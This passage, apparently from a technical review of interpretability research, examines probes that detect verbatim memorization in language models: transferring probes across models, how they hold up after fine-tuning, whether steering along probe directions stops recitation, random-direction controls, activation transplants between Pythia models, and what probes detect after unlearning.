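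Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) used maps of this kind between models of different sizes and reported that the converted probes performed well. Sadeghi and Becker (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026) tested such maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, then converted probes for truthfulness and sentiment.

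The converted probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes, which had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For example, a converted probe that keeps 85 percent of the excess over 0.5 has an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.97 for the target's own probe. The converted probe is still useful, but it makes about three times as many ranking errors, ordering about 10 in 100 pairs of texts wrongly instead of about 3.

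Neither study tested a memorization probe. Transferring one has an added difficulty because whether a text is memorized depends on the model, while whether a review is positive does not. For example, Llama may be able to recite a hymn that Qwen can't. The map predicts Llama's activations from Qwen's, so a converted probe might flag the hymn because Llama has memorized it, even though the user wants to know about Qwen.

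Sadeghi and Becker also tested one label that differs between models, namely whether the model can answer a factual question. The converted probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the above-chance AUC on this label, although the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. This is encouraging for memorization, but the models declined to answer most of the questions in the "can't answer" group, so the probe may have detected a coming refusal more than a lack of knowledge.

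The texts used to fit the map could also matter. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Recited passages are rare in ordinary text, so fitting a map to it does little to preserve a direction that varies mainly during recitation. Including passages that each model can recite might help, but testing the converted probe would still require extraction tests on the target model.

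### Reusing a probe after further training

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so its activation coordinates initially have the same meanings. Tsatsos tested whether probes remain useful after fine-tuning. He trained them on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each, the developer's chat model and a model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples generated by its R1 model.

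The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The rotation was not specific to harmful requests, because directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts when the models were trained on R1's examples.

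A probe can still separate two groups after the direction between them rotates. Suppose the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d′ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the groups are equally spread in all directions, a rotation of θ away from the probe shrinks d′ to d′ cos θ.

| Original separation (d′) | AUC before rotation | After 30 degrees | After 63 degrees |
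|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 6 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |

The same rotation can ruin one probe and barely affect another, depending on how far apart the groups were beforehand. In the models trained on R1's examples, the old probes did better than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was along directions in which the prompts hardly varied.

Fine-tuning can also make the labels for a memorization probe wrong, unlike labels for whether a request is harmful, because it can change what a model recites. A chat model may refuse to continue a song that its base model would complete, or it may have memorized its fine-tuning data. Researchers therefore have to repeat the extraction tests on the fine-tuned model before they can tell whether an old probe still works.

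Tu and colleagues' contamination detector provides the closest evidence to a memorization test. They trained it with one contaminated version of LLaMA2-7B, and it also had an AUC of at least 0.994 on a version contaminated with paraphrases, apparently without retraining. But training and testing used the same clean model, so the detector could have succeeded by recognizing that model.

#### A direction for reasoning and recall

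Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used "memorization" to mean recalling a fact, such as the capital of the United States, rather than reciting a passage. In each of four model families, a single direction separated questions that require this kind of recall from questions that require reasoning, such as arithmetic problems. They calculated a direction for each model, so this is evidence that the method works in different models, not that a direction from one model works in another.

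*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction survives further training. It compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version further trained with reinforcement learning on math problems, using 200 math questions and 200 factual ones. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The cosine was high in the early layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Probes trained on the new model still had an AUC of 1.00.

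Nabi concludes that the information survived while its direction changed. But he didn't apply the old probe to the new model, so his result doesn't show that the old probe would fail there. His two groups were very far apart, and the table shows that a probe for such groups can remain accurate after a rotation of 63 degrees. For groups that are harder to separate, the same rotation would reduce accuracy much more.

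The size of the rotation is also uncertain. Nabi compared the directions in the models' original coordinates, where a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the result. Tsatsos found that cosines calculated this way ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 for a single pair of models, depending on the prompts. In a preliminary check on other models, Tsatsos also found that reinforcement learning had hardly changed the activations. Nabi didn't train the public model himself, so it is unclear what caused the larger change in that model.

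It is also uncertain what the direction detects, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 96 percent accuracy on Nabi's questions. One group consists of math problems and the other of trivia, so their wording differs. Nabi's result is a good reason to retest a memorization probe after reinforcement learning, but it can't be used to predict how a direction for recitation would change.

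To test this directly, researchers would start with passages that both the base model and its descendant can recite, and matched controls that neither can. They would apply the base model's probe to both models, then compare its accuracy on the descendant with that of a new probe trained on the descendant. They would also need passages that only one of the models can recite. If the old probe still flagged a passage that the descendant could no longer recite, it could be responding to the text itself, or to a trace of memorization that no longer produces an exact continuation.

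## Does the direction a probe reads cause the recitation?

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space. If that direction helps cause recitation, changing the activations along it should make the model worse at predicting memorized text. Slonski found a large effect of this kind in Pythia 1B, but Rupa and Andy found almost none in Pythia 70M.

### Removing the direction at one depth

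Rupa and Andy used a projection:

h' = h − (h·w)w

Here h is the residual stream vector at one position, and w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The product h·w measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much of w from h.

For example, suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), a memorized passage produces h = (3, 1), and a novel one produces h = (1, 0). For the memorized passage, h·w is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the formula subtracts 2.6w = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). For the novel passage, h·w is 0.6, and the formula leaves (0.64, −0.48). Both vectors now score zero along w, so the old probe can't distinguish them. But the memorized passage scores 1.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), and the novel one scores 0.8. A new probe could still separate them, and the model's later layers could use the difference.

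Rupa and Andy projected a probe's direction out of the activations at depth 4 of Pythia 70M, which has six layers, and repeated their leave-one-out test. The gap at that depth fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but later layers had partly rebuilt it by depth 6. The natural-log probability of the memorized passages fell by at most 0.116 per token.

The seven memorized passages had an average log-probability of about −0.96 per token, and every control was below −3. The projection lowered the memorized average by 0.116 nats, less than 6 percent of the difference. The effect on word-for-word recitation could be larger, because the losses compound across tokens. A drop of 0.116 nats reduces a typical token's probability by 11 percent, which makes an exact 32-token continuation about 40 times less likely when a user samples. The direction may contribute to recall, but the model can predict these passages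 nearly as well without it.

### Pushing along the direction at many layers

Slonski squared the score before subtracting:

h' = h − α(h·w)²w

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Squaring is meant to change memorized tokens, which have high scores, much more than novel ones. The table shows the results of both formulas for three invented scores.

| Score along w | After projection | Squared formula, α = 0.1 | Squared formula, α = 1 |
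|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (memorized) | 0 | 1.92 | −4.16 |
| 0.6 (novel) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| −2 (novel) | 0 | −2.4 | −6 |

A weak intervention removes part of the memorized token's score, while a strong one pushes the score far past zero. Squaring also discards the sign, so a score that is already strongly negative moves further from zero.

Slonski intervened at many layers and on several types of activation, each with its own strength α. He chose the strengths with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the best and varies them. He was looking for a combination that raised the loss on memorized text to the level of novel text without changing the loss on novel text. This largely worked on his curated texts.

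The model's predictions also remained sensible. After Martin Luther King's words "one day live in a", Pythia 1B normally predicts "nation" with nearly 100 percent probability. With the intervention, its top predictions were "house" at 22 percent, "place" at 11 percent and "world" at 6 percent. Slonski concludes that the probes found features that influence recitation, and contrasts them with wheel tracks on a dirt road, which show that a car passed but can be erased without changing that fact.

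The experiment is good evidence that edits along these directions can stop recitation. The close match between the two losses is weaker evidence, because the algorithm selected strengths that produced it. Slonski doesn't say whether he tuned and tested the strengths on different texts.

### How both results can hold

When researchers remove a direction at only one depth, later layers can rebuild the signal from what remains. An earlier version of Rupa and Andy's paper, with somewhat different numbers, shows this more clearly. The gap at depth 4 fell from +0.443 to −0.193, but at depth 6 it was +0.417, slightly above the +0.372 measured without the intervention. Slonski edited many layers, so his later edits could counteract any rebuilding.

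The projection also has no adjustable strength. It sets the score to zero, which tests whether the model needs the direction at that depth. Slonski's algorithm could increase the strength until recitation failed, which tests whether a push along the direction can disrupt recitation. A model might not need a direction and still make worse predictions after a large push along it.

The probes were also trained on different tokens. Slonski trained his on tokens throughout recited stretches, while Rupa and Andy trained theirs on the final token of each passage but measured recall over the whole passage. A direction that separates passages at their final token may have little to do with how the model predicts the tokens in the middle.

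Finally, Pythia 1B is about 14 times as large as Pythia 70M, and it had memorized its test passages much better. Its average loss on memorized speeches was 0.15, compared with Pythia 70M's 0.96 on its seven passages. Nobody has published results for both interventions on the same model and passages, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

### The missing control: tuned random directions

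Slonski does not report a control experiment that keeps his formula, layers and genetic algorithm but replaces each probe's direction with a random one. If the algorithm could still find strengths that stopped recitation without damaging novel text, his result would be due more to the tuning than to the probes.

This could happen because recitation depends on nearly certain predictions, which almost any disturbance can spoil. Predictions on novel text are already less certain, so the same disturbance may harm them less.

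A small experiment in the earlier version of Rupa and Andy's paper suggests this concern is real. They added multiples of the probe's direction to the residual stream at depth 4 of Pythia 70M, and did the same with one random direction. Positive multiples of the probe's direction push activations toward the memorized side. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats per token. The increases for ordinary text come from the reported perplexities (perplexity is e raised to the average loss).

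| Amount added | Probe direction, memorized text | Probe direction, ordinary text | Random direction, memorized text | Random direction, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| +4 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| +8 | 4.24 | 1.82 | 2.35 | 0.49 |

At +8, the untuned random direction raised the loss on memorized text almost five times as much as the loss on ordinary text. An intervention can therefore seem to target memorization even when its direction is unrelated to memorization. Pushing toward the memorized side also made recall worse, whereas we would expect it to improve recall if the probe's direction drove recitation. The experiment covers only one random direction, seven memorized passages and eight ordinary sentences, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

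A convincing control would tune many random sets of directions and compare them with the probe's directions on new passages. With 19 random sets, the probe's directions would have a one-in-20 chance of ranking first by luck. Tuning directions for confidence or repetition in the same way would also help. These are harder to beat than random directions because they already affect how the model makes confident predictions.

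### Reading and steering may need different directions

A direction that is good for detecting recitation may be a poor one for stopping it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* therefore uses separate directions, a probe u and a steer v, and changes the activations by

Δh = −β(u·h)v

where β is the strength. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct tokens, a small change alters that log-probability by approximately

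g·Δh = −β(u·h)(g·v)

Suppose that recitation raises both coordinates of a toy activation to 2, but only the second affects the next-token prediction, so g = (0, 1). A probe with u = (1, 0) detects recitation perfectly. But with β = 0.5, steering along u gives Δh = (−1, 0), which doesn't change the prediction because it only alters the first coordinate. Steering along v = (0, 1) instead gives Δh = (0, −1) and lowers the log-probability by 1 nat.

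The researchers chose the pairs of directions that would lower the log-probability most at high-signal positions. On Pythia 6.9B, edits using these pairs reduced the share of memorized test sequences that the model reproduced from 89.3 to 7.0 percent, but perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2. On Pythia 2.8B, the share fell from 52.9 to 6.9 percent, and perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3. Editing activations can therefore suppress recitation in larger models, but here it also made ordinary predictions considerably worse.

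### Recitation draws on general language modeling

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) offer an explanation for this damage in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training a Pythia checkpoint in two versions. One version was trained repeatedly on a set of new passages, and the other on almost identical data without them. The second version therefore approximates the first as it would have been without training on the passages.

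To find the part of the prefix that triggers recitation, one experiment replaced a single prefix token's residual stream vector at one layer with a vector from unrelated text while the model was reciting. If the model then failed to produce the next memorized token, that token depended on the replaced vector.

Some tokens followed from nearby text, as when a closing parenthesis follows an opening one, and didn't depend on the prefix. Most of the others depended on middle-layer vectors at various positions in the prefix. Huang and colleagues found no single vector in the prefix that triggered the entire passage.

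#### Transplanting activations between models

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model, which had not. Both were versions of Pythia 160M. They used 2,000 tokens from 120 recited sequences, but excluded the tokens that the control model predicted correctly by itself, which were about a quarter of the total.

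Copying the last layer's residual stream into the control model made it produce the next memorized token 85 percent of the time. But copying activations at any single layer almost never made it produce four memorized tokens in a row.

They then tested whether the memorized token depended on weights that had learned the passage. For an MLP, they compared three success rates:

- p_none, when they copied the surrounding activations but left the MLP's input and output alone.
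- p_in, when they also copied the MLP's input, so that the control model's own weights processed it.
- p_out, when they copied the MLP's output instead, which the memorizing model's weights had computed.

The share of the effect that the control model's weights could reproduce is

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates were 10, 40 and 60 percent, R would be 30/50, or 0.6. In most layers, R was above 0.5 for both MLPs and attention, so weights never trained on the passage could produce much of the recitation. In a few early layers, R was about 0.3, and those layers probably store some of the memorized information.

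These results give reason to doubt that one direction at one depth could stop recitation. Different tokens depend on different vectors, and the model also uses the computations that produce them for ordinary text. Slonski's intervention could still work because it covers many layers and every position. But he measured side effects mainly by the loss on his matched novel texts, which might not reveal damage to other abilities, such as recalling facts.

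*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* provides evidence that memorization is more localized. Removing the roughly one in 5,000 of Pythia 1B's parameters that the researchers had linked most strongly to memorization reduced extraction of the tested sequences almost to zero. For each model size, they found a number of parameters they could remove without raising the loss on control text. Because they removed parameters rather than a direction in the activations, the result isn't evidence that a probe's direction causes recitation. The removed parameters could also be needed only to start a recitation that general computations then carry out.

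### What probes detect after unlearning

Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer produces chosen text. If unlearning stops the recitation but a probe's accuracy stays high, what the probe detects isn't enough to produce recitation.

Researchers first have to check that recitation has really stopped. Huang and colleagues took 50-token continuations that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized and applied published unlearning methods. They tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, shifting its boundaries or replacing words with similar ones. For two of the methods, the share of continuations that the model could still recite in full rose from 22 percent with the original prompt to 56 percent with the best variant. A third method, which removes neurons, resisted these variants better but often made the model repeat itself. Slonski's intervention would need a similar test before anyone could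 conclude that it blocks recitation in general.

Rupa and Andy tested probes on Pythia 70M after unlearning. The log-probability of memorized text fell, but the probes' accuracies were still 0.857, 0.929 or 1.000. These values match 12/14, 13/14 and 14/14, which fits a test on seven passages and their seven controls.

With so few texts, only a score of 14 out of 14 is clearly unusual. The 95th percentile for shuffled labels at the best depth was 0.929, which equals 13 out of 14. This threshold would be lower for a depth chosen in advance. But if a probe always classifies a passage and its control either both correctly or both incorrectly, guessing would still get at least 12 of the 14 texts right, or at least 12 wrong, in one test out of eight.

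A probe could score perfectly after unlearning even if no trace of memorization remains. Unlearning doesn't change the passages, so a probe that detects their wording would do just as well as before.

An experiment on a toy model with 810,496 parameters controls for wording. Rupa and Andy trained one copy to memorize nine continuations. They trained another copy, the teacher, on the same prefixes with new random continuations each time, so it had nothing fixed to memorize. Then they trained the memorizing model to imitate the teacher. Its recall fell by four orders of magnitude, but at depth 3 the probe's accuracy was still 0.922, compared with 0.589 for the teacher. Since the texts were the same, wording alone can't explain this difference. In this toy model, a trace of the memorization that the probe can read seems to have survived without producing recitation.

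A model can also recite text without the signal that a probe has learned to detect. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia 70M until it could recite an invented launch code, then tested a probe trained on passages the model had memorized in its original training. At almost every depth, the probe did no better than chance at distinguishing the code from a decoy.

#### Why accuracy near zero is not erasure

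Rupa and Andy's suppression method trains the model to reduce the difference between memorized and control passages along the probe's direction. After this training, the probe's accuracy was 0.000 in one test on Pythia 70M. The earlier version of the paper treats accuracy below chance as a sign of successful erasure, but the latest version corrects this.

If the method had erased the information, the probe could only have guessed, getting about 7 of 14 right. Getting all 14 wrong means it separated the groups perfectly but with the labels reversed. The latest version reverses the predictions whenever that raises the score, so it reports this result as 1.000.

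However, a reversed score doesn't guarantee that the probe would work on new passages, because leave-one-out testing can cause the reversal. Suppose that suppression makes the average scores of the memorized and control groups equal, and that the differences for three pairs of passages are +2, −1 and −1. If the researcher leaves out the first pair, the other two average −1, so the probe is trained to treat lower scores as memorized, which is wrong for the first pair. If she leaves out either of the others, the remaining average is +0.5, and the probe is wrong in the opposite direction. It is wrong every time, although the three pairs share no consistent difference. To find out whether a usable signal remains, researchers have to test the altered model on memorized passages that weren't used in the suppression.
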